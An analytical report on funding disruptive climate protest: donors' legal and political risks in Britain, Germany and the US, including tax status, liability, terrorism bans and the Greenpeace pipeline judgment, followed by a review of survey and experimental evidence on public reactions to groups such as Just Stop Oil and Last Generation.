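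In Britain, the UN special rapporteur on environmental defenders, Michel Forst, objected to the sentences in the Trowland case. The Court of Appeal held that sentencing judges should give no weight to his views or to the environmental treaty under which he works, because Parliament had never made the treaty part of English law. Clean Energy Wire reported that another UN rapporteur, Mary Lawlor, said German prosecutors were misusing section 129 to punish nonviolent acts with legitimate motives. She and other UN experts had written to the German government about the case in December 2024. Amnesty International warned that a conviction could make any support for the group a crime, according to The Daily Climate's *German climate activists face charges for 'forming a criminal organization'*.

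The criticism of section 129 is stronger than that of the M25 sentences. Germany could punish every act in the Potsdam indictment, including those involving the refinery and the Monet, with ordinary charges such as coercion and property damage. The section 129 charge mainly adds surveillance, seizures and a threat to people who only supported the group.

The deterrent effect of heavy sentences is harder to judge. The Court of Appeal observed that earlier punishments had not stopped these defendants, and their lawyer said they had expected to spend some time in prison. Hehir thought this called for "exemplary sentences", but people who have planned for prison may be the hardest to deter. The effect on potential recruits was probably greater. Just Stop Oil announced its end less than three weeks after the M25 appeal.

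Last Generation had dissolved two months before that announcement, though none of its members had faced a section 129 trial or a prison term like Hallam's. By then both groups had spent about three years asking volunteers to accept arrest, so exhaustion may explain part of what looks like deterrence in Britain.

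## What donors themselves risk in law and politics

In the M25 case, prosecutors charged the people who had planned and promoted the protest, but not the donors who had helped pay Just Stop Oil's costs. A charity that funds lawbreaking can still lose its tax status, and a prosecutor may treat a gift as help with a crime. A company can sue for its losses from a protest. Politicians and journalists can also draw public attention to a donor, even when the gift was lawful.

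### Tax status

The main American precedent is *Rev. Rul. 75-384* (1975), in which the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority, refused to exempt a group promoting world peace from income tax. The group mainly organised demonstrations at military sites, government offices and defence companies, where it urged people to block traffic, disrupt official work and stop supplies from moving.

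The officials based their reasoning on the law of charitable trusts. A trust for an illegal purpose is invalid, and a purpose is illegal if the money will pay for crime or tends to induce people to commit it. The officials added that organised lawbreaking increases the government's work, which charity should reduce. They also refused tax exemption under section 501(c)(4), the status for social welfare groups, which can lobby more freely than charities. A protest group therefore can't avoid the rule by setting up a separate advocacy arm.

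The peace group was an easy case because unlawful protest was central to its work. If an organisation has a lawful purpose, officials must decide whether its illegal activity is substantial. Wright and Rotz's *Illegality and Public Policy Considerations*, a training text for IRS staff, explains that this depends on both how serious the offences are and how much of the organisation's work they take up. A charity might keep its status despite many breaches of local pollution rules, but would lose it even if only 0.01% of its activity went into robbing banks. A brief sit-down on a road is presumably closer to the pollution example, unless the group does little else.

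The IRS (1985) told its staff that they also had to show that the organisation itself was responsible for planning and sponsoring illegal acts. They did not have to prove that anyone had committed a crime at a demonstration, since the planning and sponsorship were enough.

Funders restrict grants in response to that requirement. The Climate Emergency Fund limits its money to lawful work and checks how grantees spend it, so it can argue that any blockade is the grantee's act. That argument is weaker when a funder's documents connect the lawful spending to the illegal result. The fund selects groups for their disruptive tactics and has told donors how many arrests Just Stop Oil's protests led to. Disruption can be lawful, but an official investigating the fund's purpose would read those statements alongside the grant agreements.

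A charity can lose its tax exemption for past years too. The IRS's *Determination Letter 201924018* (2019) cited the 1975 ruling in revoking a charity's status back to the date it was granted. The director's illegal conduct was one of the reasons, though the case did not involve protest, and the charity had also lobbied heavily and made false statements in its application. Donors who relied on the IRS's public list of charities can usually keep deductions for gifts made before the IRS announces a revocation, but a donor who knew about the misconduct or shared responsibility for it may lose them.

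In England and Wales, a charity must have only charitable purposes and must benefit the public. Its purposes cannot include breaking or changing the law. It may campaign for a new law to further a charitable purpose, such as protecting the environment, if it acts lawfully and stays out of party politics. It can also fund a group that is not a charity, as the Children's Investment Fund Foundation reportedly did with Extinction Rebellion. The charity's trustees must then make sure the money pays only for work that furthers its own purposes, and they may have to repay money they misapply.

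The Charity Commission, which regulates these charities, has sometimes tried to go beyond that rule. In 2015 it pressed the Joseph Rowntree Charitable Trust to promise never again to fund Cage, a group that campaigns against counter-terrorism policies. When Cage challenged this in court, the Commission accepted that it could not make trustees give up their discretion permanently. British trustees can therefore fund a controversial group's lawful work, but should expect to explain the decision.

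### When a gift can be a crime

Giving money to a protest group is not a crime just because some of its supporters break the law. To convict a donor of aiding an offence in England, a prosecutor must prove that the donor intended to help someone commit it and knew the facts that made it a crime. The UK Supreme Court held in 2016 that foreseeing a crime is evidence of that intention but is not enough by itself. US federal law also requires that the donor intended to help and knew about the crime in advance. A donor would be guilty of conspiracy, the charge in the M25 case, only if they had joined the agreement to commit the offence. A donor who pays an office's rent is unlikely to meet any of these tests, but one who buys climbing gear after hearing which motorway the group will block could meet all of them.

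English law has another offence with a lower threshold. Under the Serious Crime Act 2007, a person can be guilty of assisting a crime if they do something that could help, believing that the crime will be committed and that their act will help. They need not want the crime to happen, though acting reasonably is a defence. A major donor who receives next month's blockade plan and then pays the organisers' wages is much more exposed than someone who gives £20 through a website.

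This makes it hard for a funder to decide how closely to supervise a group. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Protest or Riot?* (2025), Ellis Carter, an Arizona lawyer who advises foundations, says that unrestricted support makes it almost impossible to hold a funder responsible for an illegal act at a grantee's protest. But she considers it dangerous to give money without a strict agreement. She thinks the grantee should promise to use the money lawfully, release the funder from responsibility and report regularly on its work.

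Regular reports help a funder show that it took care, but they can also give it the knowledge that a prosecutor would need to prove. Reports on completed spending carry less of this risk than advance notice of a protest. The Climate Emergency Fund had no warning of the soup protest, which was awkward for its public relations but useful legally.

The US Constitution gives donors further protection. Robert Post, a constitutional scholar at Yale, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that to convict a grant-maker of fomenting violence, prosecutors would practically have to show that it was at the scene urging the crowd on. He was relying on *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), in which the Supreme Court protected even violent rhetoric unless it was likely to produce imminent lawless action. Because that case was about speech, it would help a foundation that praises civil disobedience on its website much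 more than one that knowingly bought the equipment for a particular crime.

### Bans and criminal organisations

Terrorism law removes most of these protections. In Britain, a donor commits an offence by giving money with reasonable cause to suspect that someone may use it for terrorism, even if the donor never suspected it. Money given for the benefit of a banned organisation counts as money for terrorism whatever the group spends it on, so a grant agreement limiting the money to office rent would be no defence.

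The ban on Palestine Action matters to people who fund other protest groups. When it took effect in July 2025, giving the group money became a crime with a maximum sentence of 14 years. Donors who gave before the ban did not break that law, but they had to cancel any regular payments by the day it began.

Three High Court judges ruled against the ban on Palestine Action in February 2026, but five Court of Appeal judges overturned their decision on 15 June and called the ban "justified and proportionate", according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.K.'s ban on Palestine Action under terror legislation was lawful* (2026). The ban stayed in force throughout the appeal. The group's co-founder, Huda Ammori, said she would take the case to the Supreme Court and the European Court of Human Rights. By the June ruling, police had arrested more than 3,300 people at protests over the ban, most of whom had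 only held a sign. Prosecutors had charged over 700 of them, but none had been convicted.

The June judgment offers some reassurance to people who fund open civil disobedience. Sue Carr, the chief justice, said Palestine Action was a covert organisation with secret cells that destroyed property and caused injury, not a protest group "like the suffragettes", who operated openly. Just Stop Oil's supporters generally waited for the police to arrive. But the judges gave ministers wide latitude to decide which groups to ban, so donors cannot be certain that a future government would make the same distinction.

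German authorities came closest to treating climate donors as criminals. In May 2023 they posted a notice on Last Generation's website warning that donations were punishable support for a criminal organisation. Munich prosecutors withdrew the notice and then acknowledged that they had only an initial suspicion against the group. This mattered to anyone who had just donated, because the notice had presented an accusation as settled law.

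Still, the risk behind the warning was real. Supporting a criminal organisation in Germany can lead to up to three years in prison, and a person can have the necessary intent if they recognise that they might be supporting one and accept that possibility. Investigators accused seven people of running a donation campaign that had raised at least €1.4 million for further crimes, so fundraising was part of the Munich case from the start. If the Munich court convicts the group's organisers, prosecutors will find it easier to argue that large donors supported a criminal organisation. They would have more trouble making that argument against someone who gave €5 in 2022, before judges had considered whether the group was a criminal organisation.

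No donor to Extinction Rebellion, Just Stop Oil, Last Generation or the Climate Emergency Fund appears to have been prosecuted for giving money. Abigail Disney was arrested, but for joining a blockade. Aileen Getty, Dale Vince and Christopher Hohn all acknowledged their gifts publicly, and a case against any of them would have been major news. A German investigation of a small donor might have attracted little attention, so the evidence is weaker for small donors in Germany.

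### Lawsuits and the Greenpeace judgment

A company suing over a protest does not have to meet the criminal standard of proof, but it must still connect the person it sues to the harm. In a 1982 case about a black boycott of white merchants in Mississippi, the US Supreme Court held that supporting a protest does not make someone liable for other people's violence. The merchants had to show that the group had unlawful aims and that the individual specifically intended to further them.

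An English case is much closer to grant-making. In 2010 activists from Sea Shepherd, a marine conservation group, damaged a fish farm company's cage and released the tuna inside. The company sued the group's British charity, which had raised less than £2,000 for the campaign. In 2015 the UK Supreme Court ruled three to two for the charity because its contribution had been minimal. A donor who gives more substantial help as part of a common plan to do the damage can share liability. The Climate Emergency Fund could not call its contribution minimal where it paid over 90% of a group's first budget, but a claimant would still have to prove the common plan.

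The largest recent judgment against protesters came from North Dakota. In 2016 and 2017, tens of thousands of people joined protests led by the Standing Rock Sioux Tribe against the Dakota Access oil pipeline. Energy Transfer, the pipeline's developer, sued three Greenpeace organisations, and in March 2025 a jury awarded it about $667 million. Judge James Gion cut this to $345 million that October because some damages had no legal basis, duplicated others or exceeded legal limits (Dubensky, 2025, *Judge Slashes Jury Damages in Greenpeace Case to $345 million*).

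One of the three defendants, Greenpeace Fund, raises money and makes grants. Its share of the judgment is $64.4 million. The breakdown below, in millions of dollars, comes from *Excessive, Unreasonable, and Extreme* (2026), a report by EarthRights, a legal nonprofit that wants the judgment overturned.

| Defendant | Defamation | Interference with business | Property damage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
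| Greenpeace, Inc. | 16.7 | 47.7 | 151.4 | 215.8 |
| Greenpeace International | 16.7 | 47.7 | 0.9 | 65.2 |
| Greenpeace Fund | 16.7 | 47.7 | 0 | 64.4 |

The total for Greenpeace, Inc. is the sum of the awards that EarthRights itemises. Elsewhere in its report, EarthRights puts the liability at over $235 million, which does not match that sum.

The court held Greenpeace Fund liable for public statements about the company and for delays to the pipeline and its refinancing, but not for damage on the ground. EarthRights argues that the fund had no connection to the protests, though it shared some staff with Greenpeace, Inc. The fund is also part of the Greenpeace network, so its position differs from that of a foundation that gives to an unrelated group. The judgment names no outside donor. But separate incorporation did not protect Greenpeace Fund, and it may not protect other grant-makers that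 share staff and messages with a campaign.

The claims against Greenpeace, Inc. are more worrying for protest funders. The property damage award rested partly on its nonviolence training and its funding for Indigenous trainers, which resemble the lawful work the Climate Emergency Fund pays for. WTOP News' *What to know about Greenpeace and the oil pipeline lawsuit* (2026) reports that Energy Transfer's lawyer also accused Greenpeace of paying professional protesters and supplying lockboxes, which demonstrators use to attach themselves to equipment. Greenpeace said there was no evidence for these claims. If the award stands, companies can cite it when they sue groups that pay for protest training.

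Gion entered the final judgment in February 2026 and refused a new trial on 2 November, and Greenpeace said it would appeal to the North Dakota Supreme Court, according to KFGO's *Judge denies Greenpeace request for new Dakota Access Pipeline trial* (2026). Greenpeace argues that many local jurors had bad memories of the protests and depended on the energy industry. Gion replied that every juror had sworn to be impartial, and he left the alleged legal errors to the appeal judges.

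Greenpeace International has also sued Energy Transfer in the Netherlands under a European Union directive against SLAPPs (strategic lawsuits against public participation), which companies bring mainly to silence critics through the cost and strain of litigation. In May 2026 the North Dakota Supreme Court ruled four to one that Greenpeace could not use the Dutch case to attack the jury's verdict, according to the National Law Review's *North Dakota Supreme Court Blocks Greenpeace's Collateral Attack on a Jury's Verdict* (2026). The rest of the Dutch case can continue.

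Where the lawsuit was filed made a difference. After a federal court dismissed Energy Transfer's first suit in 2019, the company refiled it within days in North Dakota, which has no law against SLAPPs. Forty states have such laws, which generally help defendants get weak cases dismissed early. A funder can check the law in the state where a group plans to protest, insure against lawsuits and avoid publishing claims it can't prove about a company.

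People who give to a charity do not become liable for its debts, so an ordinary Greenpeace donor can lose no more than the gift. But money meant for campaigning may end up going to lawyers or the company. Before the trial, the expected claim was about $300 million, which Greenpeace said was ten times its annual US budget, according to CBS News. The final judgment is more than 80 times what the Climate Emergency Fund granted in 2025.

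### Political pressure on American funders

In September 2025, after the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk, President Trump signed a national security memorandum on political violence. He told investigators to look at the people and institutions that fund such violence, and told the IRS to make sure no tax-exempt group was financing it, even indirectly. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, officials could, among other methods, build racketeering cases against foundations without a clear causal link between a grant and an illegal act.

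The presidential memorandum's examples of domestic terrorism include politically motivated trespass and civil disorder, alongside assault and rioting. An official who wanted to investigate a funder of disruptive protest could cite that wording, even if a prosecution later failed. A president cannot create a crime by memorandum, peaceful climate protest is not political violence in any ordinary sense, and concern about the climate is not among the motives the memorandum lists.

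In July 2025 Senator Ted Cruz introduced a more direct measure, the STOP FUNDERs Act, which would expose organisations to criminal charges and the loss of assets if they funded or coordinated protests that turned violent. Such a law might not apply to a group whose supporters sit quietly on a road, but it could apply to the group's funder if other people at the same protest started fighting, depending on what prosecutors had to prove about the funder's intentions.

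Congressional inquiries have named climate funders, but the best-known ones concern lawsuits against oil companies. *Finally! The Trump Treasury Department Acts to Rein in Corrupt NGOs* describes questions about financial links between the New Venture Fund, a charity that houses many smaller projects, and a law firm suing energy companies. Its author, Kohli, writes for Energy In Depth, an oil industry campaign, and is not a neutral source. He also reports a Treasury plan to make charities disclose more about fiscal sponsorship, which could affect the many protest groups that rely on sponsors.

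Threats can reduce funding for protest even if no one brings a case, and some donors have already become more cautious. Randall Kempner, who leads a coalition of climate donors, told Bloomberg that "the bark has been bigger than the bite thus far" but that people were afraid. His comments appear in energysecurityfreedom's *Big Green NGOs Suddenly Backing Off Climate Spending*, a blog post celebrating the decline in climate spending. Bloomberg also found that some donors were avoiding work on phasing out fossil fuels to avoid clashing with the administration.

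### What tax filings reveal

Journalists can identify protest funders without a government inquiry, because American charities must publish their tax returns, which name the domestic groups that receive larger grants. Public charities can usually withhold their donors' names from the public copy. Private foundations, however, must list their grants, so a wealthy family that gives through its own foundation cannot rely on an intermediary to keep the gift private.

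The Washington Free Beacon, a conservative news site, used such filings to report on Climate Defiance. In 2024 the Climate Emergency Fund gave $250,000 to the group's political arm and $243,292 to its charitable arm, according to Instapundit's *Hollywood Stars Put Big Money Behind Climate Activists*, which reposted part of the article. The grants, which totaled $493,292, supplied all the charitable arm's revenue and more than half of the two arms' combined grant revenue.

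The article began by claiming that the fund provided "nearly all" of Climate Defiance's money, but the figures in the article do not support this. They fit better with the fund's public statement that it supplied 50% of the group's budget in its second year. The fund already advertised this relationship to donors, and the filings confirmed it. But the article presented it as Hollywood money behind illegal protests and named the actors Jeremy Strong and Chelsea Handler among the backers.

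It also reported that the IRS approved Climate Defiance's tax exemption in July 2025, after the group's activists had run onto the field at the Congressional Baseball Game. The group's record of disruption did not prevent approval, even under a hostile administration. But the decision came two months before Trump's memorandum, and the IRS can review a group's status if the group's activities or the agency's priorities change.

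In December 2026 the same site published a more damaging report, *Fund Backed by Hollywood Stars Like Jane Fonda, Barbra Streisand*. Catenacci (2026) reported that the Climate Emergency Fund had accidentally released a version of its 2025 tax return that named 19 foreign grantees. They had received $964,200 in total, an average of about $51,000 each. Only the Free Beacon obtained the document, so the figures depend on its account.

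Catenacci called the funding secret, though the article acknowledged that the law did not require the fund to name these groups. The amount equals about 24% of the grants the fund made in 2025, a smaller share than the roughly 75% that went to British and other European groups in 2022. Some money for foreign groups may pass through American sponsors, but the comparison suggests that the fund has moved much of its spending back to the United States.

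The disclosure could matter more to the listed groups than the sums. Opponents can now describe them as foreign-funded, and prosecutors in their own countries may learn who pays for their organisers. The leak Catenacci described exposed grantees' names, but a similar mistake could expose donors who gave on condition of anonymity. A donor therefore needs to be ready to defend the gift in public, as Getty did after the soup protest, even if the intermediary has promised anonymity.

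## What surveys and experiments show about public opinion

Donors who publicly defend a protest grant will probably hear that disruption turns people against climate action. Researchers have tested that claim in several countries but measured different reactions. Someone delayed by a road blockade may dislike the protesters and still support their cause. They may also think better of a moderate group with similar aims, or start to see climate change as more important. Evidence about one of these four reactions is weak evidence about the others.

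Most of the measured effects are small. Some studies report them as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of people's answers. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

### Dislike of the protesters

Just Stop Oil was very unpopular in Britain. *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026) reports that only 16% of the public viewed it favourably, with figures of 33% among Labour voters and 4% among Conservative voters. In Germany, a May 2023 survey by More in Common, which researches social cohesion, found that only 8% of people sympathised with Last Generation's road blockades and 85% disagreed with them, according to Clean Energy Wire.

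Experiments also find that disruptive tactics make activists less popular. Nylund and colleagues gave 178 Australian psychology students and 511 British adults descriptions of climate protests. In some, protesters held placards at a peaceful rally, and in others they blockaded property and sprayed paint on it. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) reports that disruption could alienate people from the activists, but that the researchers found no evidence of lower support for the wider movement or for climate action. Samples of this size could easily miss a small drop in support.

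Extinction Rebellion's occupation of central London in April 2019 had a more mixed effect. Kenward and Brick (2024), in *Large-Scale Disruptive Activism Strengthened Environmental Attitudes in the United Kingdom*, surveyed a nationally representative panel of 832 people just before the protest, 540 of them during it and 442 several weeks later. The share who had heard of Extinction Rebellion rose from 9% to 50%. Average support for the disruption did not change significantly, but opinions moved further apart (d = 0.36 by the last survey).

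Kenward and Brick also ran an experiment with 1,441 other people during the first two days of the protest. Each person saw either a BBC clip about it, a Daily Mail article, a video by Extinction Rebellion or an unrelated clip. The Extinction Rebellion video raised support for the disruption by 0.6, the BBC clip raised it slightly, and the Daily Mail article had no effect. Even the Extinction Rebellion video barely increased people's intention to take part in activism (d = 0.1).

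Almost half the panel had dropped out by the last survey, and those who left may have reacted differently from those who stayed. Kenward had taken part in the protests, and Extinction Rebellion paid for the study with an anonymous donation given for evaluating its actions. He and Brick registered most of their methods before analysing the data, which left them less room to choose a flattering analysis, but they did not register the analysis of polarisation. The data are public.

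Extinction Rebellion may have escaped a backlash in 2019 because its protest was new and involved tens of thousands of people. Just Stop Oil's protests involved far fewer people, and the group soon lost control of how the press described it. Berglund and colleagues sampled newspaper articles about the group from April 2022 and June 2023 and found that the share quoting activists roughly halved between the two months. Quotes from the public and affected businesses became more common and were overwhelmingly negative.

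Dislike of Just Stop Oil may also affect how harshly people want to punish protest. In a 2023 survey, Berglund and colleagues asked about nonviolent but disruptive protest, such as blocking a road, before they mentioned the group. Only 29% favoured prison, while 39% wanted no punishment or a minor one. In a 2024 poll, a majority welcomed the sentences that the group's activists had received. The questions are not strictly comparable, because some of those sentences were for protests much larger than a single blocked road.

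### Attention to the issue

Disruptive protest makes an issue more prominent more reliably than it changes opinions about it. In polls around the time of the April 2019 protest, the share of people who named the environment among Britain's three most important issues rose from about 17% to about 27%. Kenward and Brick think the protest was mainly responsible, because the increase coincided so closely with it. However, the polls had no comparison group, and school strikes and a David Attenborough documentary were also drawing attention to the climate that spring.

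Clara Vandeweerdt, a political scientist in Copenhagen, has found the same effect in experiments. Some participants read a news article about protesters blocking a motorway in Denmark or interrupting a snooker match in Britain, and others read nothing. Those who read an article were 10 to 19 percent more likely to name climate change as a major issue, according to the University of Copenhagen's *The Paradox of Climate Protest* (2025). Some of this may be a reminder effect, since an article about climate science could also have brought the subject to mind.

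Vandeweerdt and Kenward have since tested a much wider range of coverage. They collected every mainstream British news article about a disruptive environmental protest over the two years ending in October 2025, then drew 100 at random, with widely read articles more likely to be chosen. About 26 people read each one. The table shows preliminary results from Vandeweerdt's *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects*, which compares 2,573 readers with 649 people who read no article.

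| Outcome | People who read no article | Change among readers |
|---|---|---|
| Named the environment as a top national problem | 13% | +13 |
| Supported three environmental policies, on average | 47% | +3 |
| Agreed "I see myself as an environmentalist" | 54% | −5 |
| Concern about climate change | not given | no measurable effect |
| Intention to act | not given | no measurable effect |

The changes are presumably in percentage points, because a 13% relative increase on a base of 13% would be less than two points and probably within the margin of error.

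Vandeweerdt and Kenward lean towards thinking the protests did more good than harm, because they consider policy support more important than whether people call themselves environmentalists. Of the 12 colleagues they asked, six leaned the same way, one disagreed and five thought the question too uncertain to judge. The fall in environmentalist identity may mean only that readers did not want to be associated with the people in the article. It could still matter to a movement that needs recruits, since people who see themselves as environmentalists are more likely to act.

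### Support for the cause

The Climate Emergency Fund tells donors that if a demand makes sense to people and already has wide support, raising the issue's salience "leads directly to an increase in popular support". In Vandeweerdt's Danish experiment, reading about activists who blocked a road to oppose new motorways raised salience but made people more likely to favour building the motorways. Their general concern about climate change did not change. Vandeweerdt stresses that this backlash was much smaller than the gain in attention.

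British opinion on North Sea licences also moved against the protesters at first. In May 2023 more people supported a ban on new licences than opposed it, but the two sides were equal by June and opponents of a ban were ahead by July. A YouGov poll on 31 July found that 42% thought it right to issue new licences and 27% thought it wrong. By February 2025 supporters of a ban were ahead again, by about as much as in May 2023.

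Berglund and colleagues doubt that Just Stop Oil caused the fall in support. Conservative voters accounted for most of it, and the Conservative government was arguing at the time that new licences would make Britain less dependent on imported energy. Few people knew what the protesters wanted. In a survey of 250 people that July, 83% had heard of Just Stop Oil, but only 17 (7%) could describe its demand reasonably accurately. The sample was not nationally representative, but the gap is so large that a representative sample would probably have shown it too.

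This makes a direct backlash against the demand unlikely. But ministers called Labour the "political wing of Just Stop Oil" while arguing for drilling, so the group's unpopularity may have made that argument more persuasive to Conservative voters.

Broader concern about climate change has hardly changed. In Kenward and Brick's panel, it rose slightly during the 2019 protest (d = 0.06) and was still a little higher several weeks later (d = 0.16). They could not prove that the protest caused the rise. Concern rose no faster among people who had learned about Extinction Rebellion than among those who had not, and none of the media reports in their experiment increased it. *Do protests influence environmental attitudes?* (Kountouris and Williams, 2022) compared answers to a large household survey from around the same dates and, according to Kenward and Brick, found less opposition to national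 climate measures after the protest.

Climate concern also stayed high throughout Just Stop Oil's campaign. In polls from 2021 to 2025, the share of British people worried about climate change changed little. In the survey that Berglund and colleagues commissioned, 82% called climate change an important issue, including 74% of those who had voted Conservative in 2019. These figures rule out a large, lasting loss of concern, but hot summers or other events could have offset a small one.

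Some experiments have found that extreme protest reduces support for a cause. The best-known are six by Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020), which tested tactics such as blocking highways and vandalising property on behalf of several movements, including animal rights and opposition to Donald Trump. Extreme tactics lowered support for the movement and, in most of the experiments, for its central cause. People saw the protesters as immoral and identified with them less.

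A more recent preprint, *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, reports similar results for climate protest. The actions it tested included blocking public transport and damaging infrastructure. They reduced support for the activists, willingness to join the climate movement and support for policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies, with larger reductions for more extreme actions.

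Bugden's 2020 experiment on climate protest and party loyalty in the United States was more encouraging for activists. As Kenward and Brick summarise it, disruptive protest did not necessarily reduce support for environmental causes, even among groups usually hostile to it. Any gains came mostly from people already inclined to agree. Civil disobedience therefore did little to win over hostile voters, though activists could also conclude from the result that they can ignore those voters.

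The experiments probably disagree partly because they tested different things. A researcher who writes a description of vandalism can make it as extreme as the experiment requires, whereas Vandeweerdt and Kenward used real articles, many about peaceful disruption or court cases. People may also react differently to general policies than to specific ones. The Danish readers turned against the specific demand of the people blocking the road, while the three policies in the British trial were not necessarily what the protesters in each article wanted.

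Asking people directly how a protest affected them is less reliable. Critics of disruption often cite a 2022 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, in which 46% of Americans said that nonviolent disruptive protests decreased their support for action on climate change and 13% said they increased it. But someone who never supported climate action can say that their support decreased to express annoyance, without having changed their mind.

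### Support for moderate groups

Simpson and colleagues found their positive radical flank effect in two online experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and one about climate. Participants supported a moderate group more if they had also read about a faction that used radical tactics. Radical demands alone did not have this effect. Two of these researchers had also worked on the 2020 experiments. The two sets of results are compatible, since one group can lose support while a more moderate one gains it.

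The main evidence from a real protest comes from the week in November 2022 when Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25. Social Change Lab commissioned YouGov to survey 1,741 people before the protest, and 1,415 of them answered again afterwards. The share who supported Friends of the Earth, an established environmental charity, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. Ostarek and colleagues published the research in *Nature Sustainability* in 2024.

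Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026) gives a larger increase in support for the charity, from 50.4% to 53.7%. By Social Change Lab's own account, those figures come from a single question about the charity's goals. The two increases differ by less than a percentage point, but the fund converts the larger into 2.02 million extra supporters, compared with 1.75 million from the smaller.

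The increase alone does not show a radical flank effect, because the annual UN climate conference, COP27, took place at the same time. But the researchers found that support for Friends of the Earth had risen more among people whose awareness of Just Stop Oil had grown (p = 0.007). Support for climate policies also rose over the same fortnight, but had no such link with awareness of Just Stop Oil. The researchers attribute that rise to COP27 and argue that the conference would not explain the link between awareness of Just Stop Oil and support for Friends of the Earth.

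This argument is reasonable, but the effect it supports is very small. Average awareness of Just Stop Oil rose by 0.21 points on the survey's scale, and each extra point of awareness was associated with a 0.09-point rise in support for Friends of the Earth. Multiplying the two gives about 0.02 points, roughly a third of the total 0.06-point increase in support. Most of the apparent gain of 1.75 million supporters may therefore have had nothing to do with the protest. People who noticed Just Stop Oil may also have been following the news more closely and learned about Friends of the Earth that way.

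Social Change Lab acknowledges that asking about both groups one after the other may have strengthened the contrast. Just Stop Oil's claim that 92% of British people knew its name apparently comes from the same survey. Social Change Lab considers that figure inflated, partly because the first round of questions had already mentioned the group.

Social Change Lab shared a funder with Just Stop Oil, and it could survey people before the protest because it knew the dates in advance. But the researchers preregistered their analysis and published their data. They also reported a result that did not favour the protesters, weak evidence that people with little sympathy for Friends of the Earth had become less supportive of climate policies.

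The radical flank effect has not appeared in every test. The preprint on extreme tactics found no increase in support for a more moderate climate group. The effect may depend on whether people can easily tell the radical group from the moderate one. British people had known Friends of the Earth for decades before Just Stop Oil existed, but participants in an experiment may have read only a paragraph about each group. In a young movement with no well-known moderates, the public may not distinguish moderates from radicals at all.

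### Two findings from Germany

German research seems to support both sides of the argument. Johannes Brehm and Henri Gruhl (2024) analysed over 24,000 survey responses from 2016 to 2020 and found that concern about climate change rose by an average of 1.2 percentage points in the 14 days after a protest. More in Common found that support for the climate movement halved between 2021 and 2023. Both findings can be right because they concern different attitudes, years and protests.

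| | Brehm and Gruhl | More in Common |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude measured | Concern about climate change | Support for the climate movement |
| Years covered | 2016–2020 | 2021–2023 |
| Interval | 14 days after a protest | About two years |
| Prominent protest groups | Fridays for Future, Ende Gelände, Extinction Rebellion | Last Generation |
| Result | Up 1.2 percentage points | Down from 68% to 34% |

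Climate protests in Germany increased concern about climate change, and Brehm and Gruhl found no statistically significant difference between the effects of peaceful demonstrations and civil disobedience, according to the Hertie School's *Climate protests increase concern about climate change in Germany*. The protests included school strikes and marches by Fridays for Future and actions by more confrontational groups such as Ende Gelände. The increase was larger when more people had little concern beforehand. The data end before Last Generation activists began gluing themselves to roads, so they cannot show how Germans reacted to frequent blockades.

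The method also assumes that opinion would have stayed the same without the protest. In a working paper, Streyczek (2025) found that Green Party support and environmental concern rose a day or two before protests and fell over the following three days. He found no statistically significant effect of the protests themselves. His estimates are imprecise, so they do not refute the 1.2-point increase, but they suggest that some protests happen when people are already thinking about the environment.

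More in Common's figures show how far the movement's reputation fell but not why. Table.Media's *Germany* (2023) reports that support fell in all parts of society, while climate action remained important to people. The share who thought protests often went too far rose from about half to 85%, which suggests the blockades were at least partly responsible for the fall in support. Germans also had other reasons to be less patient with climate campaigners, including high prices, which More in Common asked about in another survey that same month.

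Support has continued to fall since the blockades ended. In October 2025, nine months after Last Generation dissolved, 57% of Germans opposed frequent protests by Fridays for Future, up from 49% a year earlier, according to DPA's *Survey* (2025). Almost 70% opposed more radical actions. The blockades may have done lasting damage to peaceful groups, or the public may simply have tired of climate protest. One group's poll ratings are not enough to tell which.

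Most Germans still support climate action. DIW Berlin's *More cohesion on climate issues?* (2025) reports that 83% are concerned about climate change and 71% want politicians to do much more about it. However, the University of Hamburg's *Results from Down2Earth survey* reports that the share of people who doubt that climate change exists rose to 26%, after holding steady from 2015 to 2021. The rise began at about the same time as the blockades, but the researchers do not attribute it to protest, and they found that politicians' arguments for delay had also become popular.

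### One article and months of protest

Most of the experiments measured people's reactions within minutes after they read one article or description. Random assignment makes this a good way to isolate the effect of reading about a protest, but the results are a poor guide to what a three-year campaign will do, since the effects of repeated coverage may add up, fade or change direction.

The British trial itself suggests that these effects fade. Reading one article raised the share of people naming the environment as a top problem from 13% to about 26%. The 13% comes from people surveyed after years of Just Stop Oil coverage. If each earlier article had permanently added even a fraction of that increase, most of the country would already have been naming the environment. The fall in environmentalist identity can't have accumulated either, because 54% of people who read no article in the trial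 still called themselves environmentalists.

Participants in an experiment also pay more attention than ordinary readers. Kenward and Brick told theirs that they would be asked about what they saw. Someone who glances at a headline about soup on a painting may never learn why the protesters threw it, whereas the text shown in an experiment often explains their demand. News coverage explained the demand less often as the campaign continued. The Guardian, a relatively sympathetic newspaper, clearly stated Just Stop Oil's demand in 19 of its 27 articles about the group in April 2022, but in only two of 34 in June 2023.

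A written description also leaves out most of what follows a real protest, such as traffic delays, responses from ministers, hostile newspaper coverage, and prison sentences for some protesters. Experiments that last a few minutes cannot capture how opinions change as protests continue. Someone who was mildly sympathetic after the first blockade may be furious after the tenth, while others may become more sympathetic when they see a protester jailed.

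Surveys of real protests avoid this problem but are worse at isolating causes, because a climate conference, an election or a rise in energy prices can change opinion in the same weeks as a protest. The strongest conclusions are therefore those that both kinds of research support.

### Where the evidence is strong and where it is missing

There is good evidence that disruptive protest draws attention to its issue, at least briefly, and that the people who carry it out are usually unpopular. There is also good evidence that nonviolent disruption has not caused a large fall in concern about climate change in Britain. Funders have little reason to expect it to cause a large rise either, since concern was already high and hardly changed.

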